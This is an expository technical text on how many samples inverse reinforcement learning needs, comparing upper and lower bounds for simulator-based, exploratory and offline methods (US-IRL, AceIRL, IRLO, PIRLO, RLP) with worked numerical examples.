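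If the demonstrator's policy is unknown, the number of samples needed increases only a little. The additional term is roughly SH × ln(SAH/δ)/π_min. It does not contain 1/ε² because the learner only has to determine whether the demonstrator takes each action.

The number of states appears twice in the bound, once in SA and once in S − 1, so the total grows roughly as S²A. The first S appears because the method has to sample every state, and the second because the estimate has to be good for every feasible reward. For one fixed reward, the values V are also fixed, so the observer only needs to estimate a single average of V over the next states. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on the number of samples needed for this that doesn't depend on S. When the guarantee has to cover the least favourable V, the observer must learn the whole distribution over next states. With 100 states, four actions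 and the same H, ε and δ, the bound is in the tens of billions.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) avoid the additional S in their bound by comparing one fixed reward from each set. They report that uniform sampling then needs about γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithms, where ε is an error in Q-values. Metelli and colleagues also prove that the larger number of samples is unavoidable, up to logarithms, when the error is measured by the Hausdorff distance.

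### Exploring without a simulator

A simulator that can place the agent in any state is often unavailable. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent at a junction of four paths that lead to different objects. A human adviser recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The adviser may prefer carrots, or may prefer treasure but know that the path to it is nearly impassable. The agent can find out only by walking the paths.

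The algorithm in that paper, AceIRL, lets the agent explore from the start state and ask the demonstrator for an action wherever it goes. It therefore dispenses with the simulator but still needs a demonstrator who answers questions. A simplified version, AceIRL Greedy, repeats four steps:

1. For each state, action and step, compute how uncertain the reward still is. The uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n with the number of visits n.
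2. Treat the uncertainty as if it were a reward, and use the estimated transition probabilities to plan the route that collects the most of it.
3. Follow this route for a batch of runs, recording the transitions and the demonstrator's answers.
4. Stop if the total uncertainty along the worst route from the start is at most ε/4.

The full version improves the planning by predicting how much a batch of runs will reduce the uncertainty, instead of targeting the places where it is currently largest. It also excludes routes that no plausibly optimal policy would take, since errors there would not affect what the agent eventually does. Finding the best exploration policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

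AceIRL measures error by lost value. For every reward in the true set, the estimated set must contain one whose optimal policies lose at most ε under the true reward, and a matching condition applies to every reward in the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues point out that an observer without a simulator cannot estimate the reward to within ε in every state, since it may almost never reach some states.

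With rewards between 0 and 1, both versions of AceIRL need at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples, up to logarithms. Uniform sampling with a simulator has the same bound under this measure of error, so in the worst case the simulator doesn't improve the guarantee at all. For the full version there is an alternative bound of about

H⁴SA/gap² × (ε′/ε)²,

where the gap is the margin by which the best action beats its alternatives under the closest true reward, and ε′ is the accuracy just before the final batch. With short batches, ε′ is already near its final value, so the bound depends mainly on the gap. With long batches, the advantage over uniform sampling disappears.

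The exponents in H⁵ and H² overstate how much worse AceIRL is than US-IRL, because AceIRL's bound is for the loss in value and US-IRL's is for the error in the reward. Metelli and colleagues prove that an error of ε in the reward can become a loss of 2Hε in value. Keeping the loss in value below ε with US-IRL therefore requires 4H² times as many samples, which raises H² to H⁴. AceIRL's bound also lacks the second factor of S. Its guarantee is defined for every reward in each set, but Metelli and colleagues read it as holding for a fixed reward from each, which would explain the difference. They also note that the rewards AceIRL recovers may lie outside the permitted range.

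### When the observer rules out some rewards

The feasible set is very large, so an observer may want to shrink it with reasonable assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state, stays the same at every step, or favours the demonstrator's actions by some minimum margin. Metelli and colleagues show that under any of these assumptions, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can produce a large error in the set.

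Their example for rewards that depend only on the state amounts to a fork in a road. The left path leads to a meadow with probability 0.51 and otherwise to a swamp. The right path leads to each with probability 0.5. The demonstrator goes left. Only the rewards of the meadow and the swamp can explain this choice, so the meadow's reward must be at least as high as the swamp's.

Suppose the observer's estimate for the left path is 0.49 instead of 0.51. Going left then appears to make the swamp slightly more likely, so the observer concludes that the swamp's reward must be at least as high as the meadow's. One true explanation gives the meadow a reward of 1 and the swamp a reward of −1. The closest reward in the estimated set gives both 0, so the distance is 1, the worst possible. It would still be 1 if the two probabilities were 0.5001 and 0.4999.

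This problem does not arise if the reward can also depend on the action. With the estimate of 0.49 and the rewards 1 and −1, going left appears to earn 0.02 less than going right. Adding 0.01 to the reward for going left and subtracting 0.01 from the reward for going right makes the demonstrator's choice optimal again. The estimated set therefore contains a reward very close to the true one.

The observer at the fork must determine whether the true probability is above or below one half. If it is 0.51, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 18,400 tries for 95 per cent confidence, and if it is 0.501, about 1.8 million. Because the probability can be arbitrarily close to one half, no single sample size is enough for all such problems.

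A similar difficulty arises when the reward must be the same at every step but the demonstrator takes different actions in the same state at different steps. A bonus for one of the actions cannot explain the switch, so the explanation has to depend on where the actions lead, and a small error in estimating that can invalidate it. Metelli and colleagues construct a case where the true and estimated sets of rewards are at least ¼ apart however small the error is.

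If the observer requires the demonstrated action to be better by some margin, the estimated set of rewards can be empty. Suppose the agent at the fork stays in the meadow or the swamp for 100 further steps, collecting its reward at each one. With a probability of 0.51, rewards between −1 and 1 can favour going left by as much as 4. Half of that comes from the reward for the choice itself and half from the 100 steps afterwards. If the observer estimates the probability as exactly 0.5, the second half disappears, and no reward gives a margin above 2. An observer who requires a margin of 4 would then conclude that no reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

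### Looking for one reward with a margin

Komanduru and Honorio restrict the reward to depend only on the state, but they avoid this difficulty by seeking a single reward and letting the number of samples depend on the margin β. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is known and never randomises. For each state s and each alternative action a, let F(s, a) be the vector of S numbers such that γF(s, a)·R is the value lost by taking a once in s. These vectors depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, and the policy is optimal for R exactly when F(s, a)·R ≥ 0 for every such s and a.

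The zero reward and every other constant reward satisfy this condition. To exclude them, Komanduru and Honorio look for the smallest reward that makes every deviation costly:

minimise Σ|R(s)| subject to F̂(s, a)·R ≥ 1 for every alternative action in every state,

where F̂ comes from the estimated transition probabilities. This is a form of support vector machine, a standard method for separating points by as wide a margin as possible. It is "L1-regularised" because it minimises the sum of absolute values, which also tends to produce rewards that are zero in many states.

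In the house, each deviation loses 0.75 under the original reward, so F·R = 0.75/0.8 = 0.9375. The absolute rewards add up to 1, and no other reward of that size does better, so β = 0.9375 in these units. With exact transition probabilities, one solution is a reward of 1.07 in the warm room and 0 in the cold one. A reward of 0.53 in the warm room and −0.53 in the cold one has the same total size and is equally good, so even this method doesn't determine a unique reward.

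The proof that the solution also works in the true environment is short. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within η of the true F, and let R̂ be the solution. Then

F(s, a)·R̂ ≥ 1 − η × Σ|R̂(s)|,

so the solution is safe if it is small enough. A reward of total size 1 with true margin β has a margin of at least β − η under the estimates. Dividing it by β − η therefore gives a reward that meets all the constraints and has a total size of 1/(β − η). The solution R̂ is the smallest such reward, so it is no larger. The right-hand side is then at least 1 − η/(β − η), which is non-negative when η ≤ β/2.

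It remains to estimate F to within β/2. An error in the transition probabilities grows when it passes through F, by a factor of up to 2((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The theorem follows:

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) × ((d − 1)γ + 1)²/(1 − γ)⁴ × ln(4SA/δ).

Here α is the probability of the state the agent is least likely to be in one step after the start. If the agent in the house starts in the cold room and tries the door, it stays in the cold room with probability ¼, so α = ¼. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, m is about 3.4 million.

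The rate S² log(SA)/β² given earlier is Komanduru and Honorio's summary of this bound for d = S, and it leaves out α. Because the probabilities of reaching the S states in one step add up to 1, α is at most 1/S, so the bound grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA)/β². In their proof, m appears to be the number of samples for each action, so the total would also be proportional to A.

At the fork in the road, the largest possible margin is proportional to how far the left path's probability is from one half. The bound therefore becomes infinite when that probability is exactly one half, where the choice of path gives no information about the meadow and the swamp. An observer usually doesn't know β in advance, but can check the solution afterwards. By the inequality above, the solution is safe if η times its total size is at most 1, and the observer can compute both η and the total size from the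 data.

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032, using 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. They counted a trial as a success if the recovered reward made the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. Their method succeeded in almost all trials once the number of samples exceeded the order of magnitude given in their summary, S² log(SA)/β², which is about 8 million for five states and five actions. Ng and Russell's linear programme and three other methods succeeded far less often. With its constants included, and with α = 1/5 and δ = 0.05, the full theorem requires about 700 million samples for the five-state case.

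## Lower bounds: the samples every method needs

US-IRL needs millions of samples even for a house with two rooms, which may be because the algorithm is wasteful or because the problem is hard. A lower bound can settle this by showing that every method needs at least a certain number of samples on some problem in a class.

The usual proof of a lower bound constructs problems that produce nearly identical data but have different correct answers. A method that answers correctly on all of them must tell them apart, which takes a minimum amount of data.

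### A coin that decides which action is best

Suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails for a coin that comes up heads with probability either 0.51 or 0.49. The optimal bet is heads if the probability is 0.51 and tails if it is 0.49. An observer can toss the coin as many times as it likes to find out which bet is optimal.

An observer that always answers "heads" is right about the first coin without seeing any tosses, so the argument must require a small probability of error for both coins.

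The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can separate two probability distributions. For one toss of these coins it is

0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) ≈ 0.0008.

Divergences of independent tosses add up, so n tosses have a divergence of 0.0008n. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, every rule for deciding between the coins satisfies

P(wrong with the first coin) + P(wrong with the second coin) ≥ ½ exp(−0.0008n).

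If both probabilities are at most δ, the left side is at most 2δ, and therefore

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / 0.0008.

For δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 2,000 tosses. The best rule, which is to go with the majority of the tosses, needs about 6,800, and Hoeffding's inequality gave 18,400 for the same bias at the fork in the road. The lower bound is too small by a factor of about three, but it has the right form. The divergence is close to 8 times the square of the coin's distance from one half, so halving that distance quadruples the number of tosses any method needs.

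With more than two candidate problems, Fano's inequality often gives a better bound. If the data come from one of M equally likely problems, then

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M,

where I is the information that the data carry about which problem is the true one. I is at most the largest divergence between the data of any two of the problems. If each sample contributes at most 0.0008, a method needs about 3,500 samples to be right half the time among 1,024 problems, and about 7,800 among a million. The requirement grows with the logarithm of M, so a good construction has a great many problems that are all hard to tell apart.

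### Problems arranged on a sphere

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) uses Fano's inequality to lower-bound the number of samples needed to find a single reward with margin β. Its problems have S states, two actions and rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which leads to each state with probability 1/S. The second action's transition probabilities differ slightly from 1/S, and only these probabilities vary between problems.

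The first action leads to a uniformly random state, so deviating once to the second action changes only the agent's next state. The demonstrator is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expected reward of the next state under the second action is no higher than the average reward over all states.

With three states, we can draw the construction on a circle. Adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it changes nothing here, so each reward amounts to a direction in a plane. Suppose we place 12 points on the circle, 30 degrees apart. For each arc between neighbouring points, there are probabilities for the second action that make the demonstrator optimal exactly when the reward's direction lies in that arc. This gives 12 problems, and a reward from inside one arc fails in the other 11. The margin is largest at the midpoint of an arc. Using 36 points triples the number of problems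 but reduces that margin to about a third of its size.

With more states, the circle becomes a sphere in S − 1 dimensions, and the arcs become the faces of a solid whose corners lie on the sphere. For example, four states and 12 evenly spread corners give an icosahedron, which has 20 faces and therefore gives 20 problems. A set of points on a sphere that are all at least a fixed minimum angle apart is called a spherical code.

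Let κ be the distance between the second action's probabilities and the uniform ones. Komanduru and Honorio show that the divergence between two problems is at most 2Sκ²/(1 − Sκ) per observed transition. The two rates they report use only S equally spaced corners, which give S problems and a margin of β = κ/√(S − 2). By Fano's inequality, every method then fails at least half the time if the number of transitions m satisfies

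m ≤ (½ ln S − ln 2) × (1 − Sκ)/(2Sκ²) + 1.

The probabilities have to stay positive, which limits κ, and the rates assume that κ is at most 1/√(2S(S − 1)). At this limit, the bound is of order S log S and the margin is about 0.7/S^1.5. For 100 states, the margin is 0.0007 and the bound is only 47 transitions.

For smaller margins, below about 0.7/S^1.5, the bound is of order log S/(S²β²). At the top of this range it is again of order S log S, and for a fixed number of states it grows without limit as the margin shrinks. The S² in the denominator does not show that problems with more states are easier, because the range of margins also shrinks as S grows.

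This bound is far below the number of samples that methods are known to need. For seven states and β = 0.0032, it gives about 370 transitions. With seven actions and the same β, the rate for Komanduru and Honorio's own 2019 method, S² log(SA)/β², gives about 19 million. In their simulations of that size, all five methods they tried succeeded less than half the time near or below the lower bound and improved only well above it. This is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence that the bound is close to the true minimum, since a method that needs millions of samples will also fail with 370.

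The theorem doesn't show how the sample requirement depends on the number of actions, because that number is always two. The horizon and the discount factor don't appear in the bound, because a deviation affects only one step. The failure probability is fixed at one half, and there is no accuracy parameter ε because a reward either makes the demonstrator optimal or doesn't.

The number m is the length of a single observed run, although Metelli and colleagues describe it as a number of trajectories. It counts only environment samples. The demonstrator acts identically in every problem, so watching it would not help tell the problems apart.

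### A hidden action and a hidden pattern

Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound that does depend on A, H, ε and δ. It applies to a learner with simulator access that knows the demonstrator's policy and has to estimate the whole feasible set to within ε. If the transition probabilities can change from step to step, the expected number of samples is at least of order

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S).

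If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. The bound also covers methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones and adaptively determine when to stop. US-IRL matches both rates up to logarithmic factors, so no method's sample size can grow much more slowly.

The proof uses two constructions, one for each term in the brackets. In both, the agent waits at the start for a random number of steps and then moves at random to one of roughly S states, where the demonstrator always takes action a₀.

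In the first construction, every action in these states leads to a left or a right dead end with probability ½ each, and the agent stays there until the end. The only possible exception is a single action a*, in one state at one step, which leads to the right dead end with probability ½ + ε′.

For example, suppose ε′ = 0.02, 10 steps remain after the choice, and the reward per step is 1 in the left dead end and −1 in the right one. If a* is exceptional, taking it instead of a₀ loses 0.02 × 2 × 10 = 0.4 in later reward. A demonstrator who takes a₀ is then still optimal if the immediate reward is 1 for a* and only 0.6 for a₀. If a* is an ordinary action, there is no later loss, so the immediate reward for a₀ must be at least as high as for a*. The nearest reward that satisfies this gives both actions 0.8.

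The two feasible sets are therefore at least 0.2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than 0.1 to both. To reach an accuracy of ε = 0.1, a learner must determine whether a* is exceptional, which means distinguishing a fair coin from one that comes up heads 52 per cent of the time. The earlier calculation for two coins shows that this takes about 2,000 samples for δ = 0.05.

The bias ε′ that matters is about 2ε divided by the number of steps left, so the number of samples needed for one action is proportional to H² log(1/δ)/ε². The learner doesn't know where the exception might be, so it has to check every action in every state at every step. This multiplies the number of samples by SAH and gives the log(1/δ) term in the bound. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, there are only SA combinations to check, so the bound has H² instead of H³.

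The second construction produces the extra S. Action a₀ leads to one of about S/2 dead ends with equal probability. Each of the other actions makes half of the dead ends slightly more likely, by a factor of 1 + ε′, and the other half slightly less likely. The learner has to find out which dead ends each of these actions makes more likely.

Suppose the reward is −1 in the likelier dead ends and 1 in the others. The action then leads to a worse future than a₀, so it can have a higher immediate reward without becoming the better choice. If the learner assumes the wrong pattern, the same reward no longer explains the demonstrator's choices. Metelli and colleagues show that with D dead ends there are at least 2^(D/5) patterns, any two of which differ in a fixed share of places. With 100 dead ends, that is about a million patterns.

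The logarithm of this number, which appears in Fano's inequality, is proportional to S, and one sample carries at most about 2ε′² of information. Each action therefore requires a number of samples proportional to S/ε′². A sample shows the learner only one dead end and reveals little about the other 99.

### The bound in numbers

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, H³SA/ε² is 4 million. The bracketed factor, log(1/δ) + S, is about 3 + 10, so the leading term is about 52 million samples, 40 million of which come from the S in the brackets. The logarithm exceeds S here only when δ is below about 0.00005.

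This figure leaves out the theorem's constants. Including them (1/1024 in front, ½ before the logarithm and 1/5 before S) reduces the 52 million to about 14,000. US-IRL's upper bound for the same problem is about 4 billion. The example also lies slightly outside the theorem's conditions, which include H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32, and at ε = 0.1 the second construction needs a horizon of about 30. The theorem is therefore a much better guide to how the number of samples required grows (halving ε quadruples it) than to its actual size.

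### How much of the cost is demonstrations

None of the 52 million samples are demonstrations, because the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. Metelli and colleagues prove a separate bound for the opposite case, where the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the policy.

If the demonstrator never randomises, one query for each state and step is enough, which is 100 queries in the example. Otherwise, the number depends on π_min, the probability of the rarest action it takes. The lower-bound construction compares a demonstrator that always takes a₀ with one that takes a second action with probability π_min in one state at one step. Their feasible sets are 1 apart however small π_min is, as in the earlier example of an observer who missed one of two equally good actions.

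The learner can tell the two demonstrators apart only by seeing the rare action. The expected number of queries is at least

SH/8 × ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π_min)).

Like the corresponding term in US-IRL's bound, this number doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

For one state at one step, with π_min = δ = 0.05, the argument shows that at least 32 visits are needed. The earlier direct calculation showed that 59 are enough, so this bound is fairly tight. For the whole example, the bound is 730 queries, or about 5,800 without the factor of 1/8. With constants dropped from both counts, the environment samples outnumber the demonstrator's choices by about 9,000 to 1. The two counts would be equal only if the demonstrator's rarest action had a probability of about six in a million.

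The ratio depends on the accuracy. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the environment samples by 100 and leaves the demonstrations unchanged.

The 5,800 choices are queries to a demonstrator that can answer in any state. A recorded trajectory contains one choice per step, so collecting that many choices takes at least 580 trajectories of 10 steps each, and more if the demonstrator rarely visits some states. A separate lower bound applies to fixed recordings.

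The number of demonstrations can be the main constraint on a learner that only imitates. Foster and colleagues' two-state problem gives a lower bound on this number, since the problem is hard even for a learner that knows the dynamics.

### Comparison with learning from a known reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner knows or observes the reward and has to find a policy that is within ε of the best. In reward-free exploration, it first explores without any reward, then receives one and has to produce a good policy for it without further samples. For reward-free exploration, Metelli and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jin and colleagues (2020) and Kaufmann and colleagues (2021). The table compares the bounds for transition probabilities that can change from step to step, again for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

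| Problem | Lower bound, constants dropped | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | H³SA/ε² × log(1/δ) | 12 million |
| Reward-free exploration | H²SA/ε² × (H log(1/δ) + S) | 16 million |
| Estimating the feasible set | H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S) | 52 million |

The extra S appears in both problems where the learner samples without knowing the reward, because its estimates have to be good for every possible reward, as with US-IRL. Metelli and colleagues borrowed much of their second construction from work on reward-free exploration, and they leave the exact relation between the two problems open.

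The numbers in the last column are not strictly comparable. The first two bounds count whole runs and measure ε as lost value. The third counts single transitions and measures ε as error in the reward, and converting that error into lost value can multiply it by up to 2H.

### Typical problems

A lower bound of this kind shows that some problem in the class is hard, and the problems in these proofs are unusual. Their actions differ by barely detectable amounts, and the consequences last until the end of the run. The second construction also needs actions that can lead to about half of all the states. In the two-room house an action can lead to at most two states, and on a grid a move can usually lead to only a few neighbouring cells. If the observer knows which few states an action can lead to, there is no long pattern to discover, so the argument for the extra S no longer applies.

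The target is also demanding because it requires accuracy in every state. Metelli and colleagues note that their proof can be extended to learners without a simulator, but the error must then be weighted by how often a policy could visit each state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bound for a particular problem usually depends on the gaps in value between the best action and the others, and large gaps make the problem easy. A learner trying to recover every feasible reward cannot rely on these gaps, because they differ from one feasible reward to the next and the zero reward has none. Metelli and colleagues list finding a replacement as an open question. Until someone finds one, there is no general way to work out how many fewer samples a particular problem needs than the worst case.

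## Learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories

US-IRL and AceIRL both let the observer ask for more data, either another transition or the demonstrator's action in a state of interest. This is often impossible or risky. Nobody can ask a driver recorded last year what she would have done at a different junction, and testing manoeuvres to learn a real helicopter's dynamics could destroy it.

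In the offline setting, the observer has n demonstrated trajectories and perhaps a second dataset of K runs that another policy, called the behaviour policy, produced in the same environment. These runs are useful because a demonstrator that rarely varies its actions reveals little about where other actions lead.

### A door nobody opens

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors, and each run lasts two steps. The left door leads to a bedroom. The right door leads to a garden with probability q and otherwise to the same bedroom. The demonstrator and the behaviour policy both always go left, so every recorded run goes from the hall through the left door to the bedroom.

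One candidate reward gives 1 for each step in the hall or the garden and 0 for each step in the bedroom. If q = 0, no policy can earn more than the demonstrator's return of 1, so the compatibility gap is 0. If q = 1, going right earns 2 and the gap is 1. The recordings are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the gap is wrong by at least ½ in one of them. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no algorithm can estimate the gap offline in general, even from infinitely many trajectories.

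The garden's reward is just as uncertain. If q = 0, no action leads to the garden, so its reward can be any number. If q is above 0 and rewards depend only on the room, the garden's reward can be at most the bedroom's. The observer can't tell which of these two feasible sets is correct.

### The rewards that recordings can settle

The feasible set in the previous two sections required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) require only that the policy earn the highest possible return from the start, so the observer no longer needs to know what the demonstrator would do in unvisited states such as the garden.

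The old definition would leave very little to learn offline. In a state with no recordings, the observer would have to make every action optimal, wherever it might lead, and that is possible only if all the next states have equal value. Lazzati and colleagues consider a behaviour policy that misses at least one state at every step. They show that, after the first step, the only rewards certain to be feasible don't depend on the transition probabilities, because they give the demonstrator the same amount in every state it visits at a given step, and no more than that for other actions.

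Even the new feasible set depends on transitions that the recordings may not contain. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace it with two sets that the observer can learn. Let p′ be any transition model that agrees with the true one wherever the behaviour policy goes, and let R(p′) be the feasible set under p′. Then

- the sub-feasible set is the intersection of all the R(p′), so it contains the rewards that explain the demonstrator however the missing transitions turn out;
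- the super-feasible set is the union of all the R(p′), so it contains the rewards that explain the demonstrator for at least one way they could turn out.

In the house with the hall, suppose the observer knows that the right door leads to the garden or the bedroom, but doesn't know q. Write l and r for the rewards of going left and right, and b and g for the rewards of being in the bedroom and the garden. A reward is in the sub-feasible set if l + b ≥ r + max(b, g), and in the super-feasible set if l + b ≥ r + min(b, g).

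| Left | Right | Bedroom | Garden | Does the reward explain the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Certainly |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Only if the right door never leads to the garden |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Certainly not |

More runs of the same kind will never determine whether the rewards in the middle row are feasible. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the two sets are the tightest possible given the data. Any larger subset would include a reward that is infeasible in some environment consistent with the same recordings, and any smaller superset would exclude a reward that could be feasible. Both sets equal the true feasible set if the behaviour policy covers everything an agent could reach.

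### How many runs the two sets take

Lazzati and colleagues' simpler algorithm, IRLO, assumes that the demonstrator never randomises and that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator visits. It identifies those states and actions from the demonstrations and estimates transition probabilities from the second dataset. To test a candidate reward, it works backwards from the last step and computes the highest and lowest value that each action the demonstrator avoided could have, given what is missing from the data.

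The number of demonstrations needed is about

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/d_E,

where d_E is the smallest nonzero probability that the demonstrator is in a given state at a given step. Like US-IRL's queries to the demonstrator, this number doesn't depend on ε. If the rarest state turns up in one run in a hundred, 299 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For a demonstrator that never randomises, the rarest action matters only through how rarely the demonstrator reaches the state where it takes it.

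The second dataset has to be much larger. Up to logarithms and constants, IRLO needs

K ≈ H³Z/ε² × ln(1/δ) × (ln(1/δ) + S) + ln(1/δ)/d_b,

where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy visits, and d_b is the probability of the rarest of them. Here ε is the error in the reward added up over the H steps. At each step, the error is an average over the recorded visits, plus the largest error among combinations that never occur. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, full coverage means Z = 400. An average error of 0.1 per step corresponds to ε = 1, and the leading term is then about 16 million runs.

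Poor coverage doesn't necessarily make this number larger. An action that the behaviour policy never takes adds nothing to Z, although it widens the difference between the subset and the superset. An action that it takes once in a million runs is a bigger problem because the observer needs millions of runs to find out that the policy ever takes it. Lazzati and colleagues suggest treating everything below a chosen visit probability as if it never happened. The two sets then bracket the feasible set more loosely, but the chosen threshold replaces the tiny probability in the bound.

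IRLO's sets are only approximately right, so its estimated subset may contain rewards that don't explain the demonstrator. A second algorithm, PIRLO, avoids this through pessimism. It considers every transition model within a margin of error around the estimate. A reward stays in the subset only if it passes under all of these models, and stays in the superset if it passes under any of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates. (The empty set and the set of all rewards would also satisfy this, so PIRLO comes with an accuracy guarantee too.)

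This protection adds a term of order

H⁶/(d ε²) × ln(1/δ) × (ln(1/δ) + S),

where d is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy takes one of the demonstrator's actions on the demonstrator's route. With d = 0.01, the requirement in the example rises from 16 million runs to about 4 billion. Lazzati and colleagues don't prove a lower bound, so a better algorithm may need far fewer. They suggest using PIRLO to check rewards that other methods produce, and they tried it on recorded highway driving.

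### When the demonstrations are the only data

If the observer has only demonstrations, the behaviour policy and the demonstrator's policy are the same. IRLO's bound then no longer depends on the number of actions, but the subset becomes much less interesting.

Suppose a commuter always takes a toll road, and the recordings contain no trips on the free road. She probably dislikes paying but likes arriving early. The observer can't be certain of this, because the free road might be just as fast, and then a reward that makes the toll road less pleasant in itself would not explain her choice. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, with data from the demonstrator alone, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the demonstrator's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state.

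The observer can therefore never be sure that the demonstrator accepted a lower reward now for a higher one later. A reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for everything else is always certain to fit, and an agent that optimises it copies the demonstrator. Lazzati and colleagues note that this brings the method close to behavioural cloning, with the same limitations. The observer can allow other explanations if it knows where the free road leads, unless that road leads to exactly the same outcomes as the toll road.

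### A reward that is safe to optimise

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) want a reward that an agent can be trained on without losing much. They start from the formula that builds each feasible reward from a table of values V and penalties c. This formula is their reward mapping, and their learner estimates it from the recorded trajectories.

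The error measure compares the rewards that the true and estimated mappings produce from the same pair (V, c). For a chosen evaluation policy, the error at each step is the absolute difference between the policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states it visits. The overall error is the largest of these averages over all steps and all pairs. This measure is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, which doesn't require the two rewards to come from the same pair.

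A small error on this measure does not make an estimated reward safe for training. In the house with the hall, the estimate could be correct for going left and far too high for going right. The error on the demonstrator's route would be zero, but an agent trained on this reward would go right.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also require the estimate r̂ to be no higher than the true reward r for any state, action and step. Suppose π is optimal under r, π̂ is optimal under r̂, and the error measured on π is at most ε. Then

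return of π̂ under r ≥ return of π̂ under r̂ ≥ return of π under r̂ ≥ return of π under r − ε.

The first inequality holds because r̂ is never too high, the second because π̂ is optimal under r̂, and the third because the error on π is small. An agent trained on r̂ therefore loses at most ε. The demonstrator's policy can serve as π because it is optimal under every feasible reward. The guarantee ensures that the true pair (V, c) yields a usable reward, but it doesn't identify which pair is the true one.

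Their offline algorithm, RLP ("reward learning with pessimism"), meets both requirements in two steps. It estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions from the recordings, then subtracts an allowance for error from each reward. The allowance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of recorded visits. For an action with no recordings, the allowance is of the order of H, so going right gets a very low reward.

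Pessimism of this kind comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains it with an example in which a learner estimates the average rewards of three options from old data and then chooses one. A learner that picks the highest estimate needs good data on all three, because an option with few observations may look good by luck. If the learner picks the option with the highest lower confidence limit, its loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option.

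### The coverage coefficient

The number of runs RLP needs depends on how well the recordings cover the evaluation policy. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, an upper bound on

(1/HS) × Σ P(evaluation policy is at s, a, h) / P(behaviour policy is at s, a, h),

where the sum is over all states, actions and steps. If the two policies are the same and never randomise, C can be 1. If the behaviour policy picks one of four actions at random and the actions don't affect where the agent goes, C = 4 is enough for an evaluation policy that never randomises. If the evaluation policy ever does something that the behaviour policy never does, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

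Because C is an average, a single gap in coverage has a limited effect. Suppose the evaluation policy takes some action at one step in half of its runs, while the behaviour policy takes it in one run in a thousand. The ratio is 500, but with S = H = 10 it adds only 5 to C.

RLP's theorem requires, up to logarithms and constants,

K ≈ H⁴S²C/ε² + H²SC/(π_min ε),

where π_min is again the probability of the demonstrator's rarest action. Each recorded state must come with an action that the demonstrator would take there. The second term disappears if the recordings instead say whether the demonstrator would ever take the recorded action. With S = H = 10 and ε = 1, the leading term is a million runs times C, and the second term is equally large only if π_min is as low as 0.001.

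When the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's own and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, H³ replaces H⁴ and the assumption about π_min is not needed. The observer can then use demonstrations alone, with C = 1. In the example, the leading term is 100,000 trajectories, and another term proportional to 1/ε is about as large. Foster and colleagues' bound for behavioural cloning gives about 2,800 trajectories, with four actions and δ = 0.05, if the demonstrator never randomises and uses the same rule at every step.

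Zhao and colleagues also prove that every offline method needs at least on the order of

H²SC × min(S, A)/ε²

runs on some problem, even to succeed with probability 2/3. If there are at least as many actions as states, this matches RLP's bound except for a factor of H² and logarithms. With ten states and four actions, it is 4,000 runs times C, compared with RLP's million. Zhao and colleagues attribute the minimum of S and A to the way they construct the hard problems and leave open whether S could replace it.

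### Collecting the recordings first

RLE ("reward learning with exploration") is Zhao and colleagues' method for a learner that can still act in the environment and see the demonstrator's choices as it goes. It reduces the problem to reward-free exploration followed by offline learning. An exploration routine by Li and colleagues (2023) first estimates which states policies can reach, then uses these estimates to build a mixture of policies that covers every other policy with a coefficient of about A. The learner records runs from this mixture and passes a subset of them to RLP for offline learning.

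The resulting bound is H⁴S²A/ε² runs, plus a term in 1/(π_min ε), and it holds for every evaluation policy at once. Zhao and colleagues get the same leading term for AceIRL when its guarantee must cover every pair (V, c) at once. They also construct pairs of problems that are identical under AceIRL's measure even though their reward mappings are far apart. For RLE's setting, they prove a lower bound of H³SA × min(S, A)/ε².

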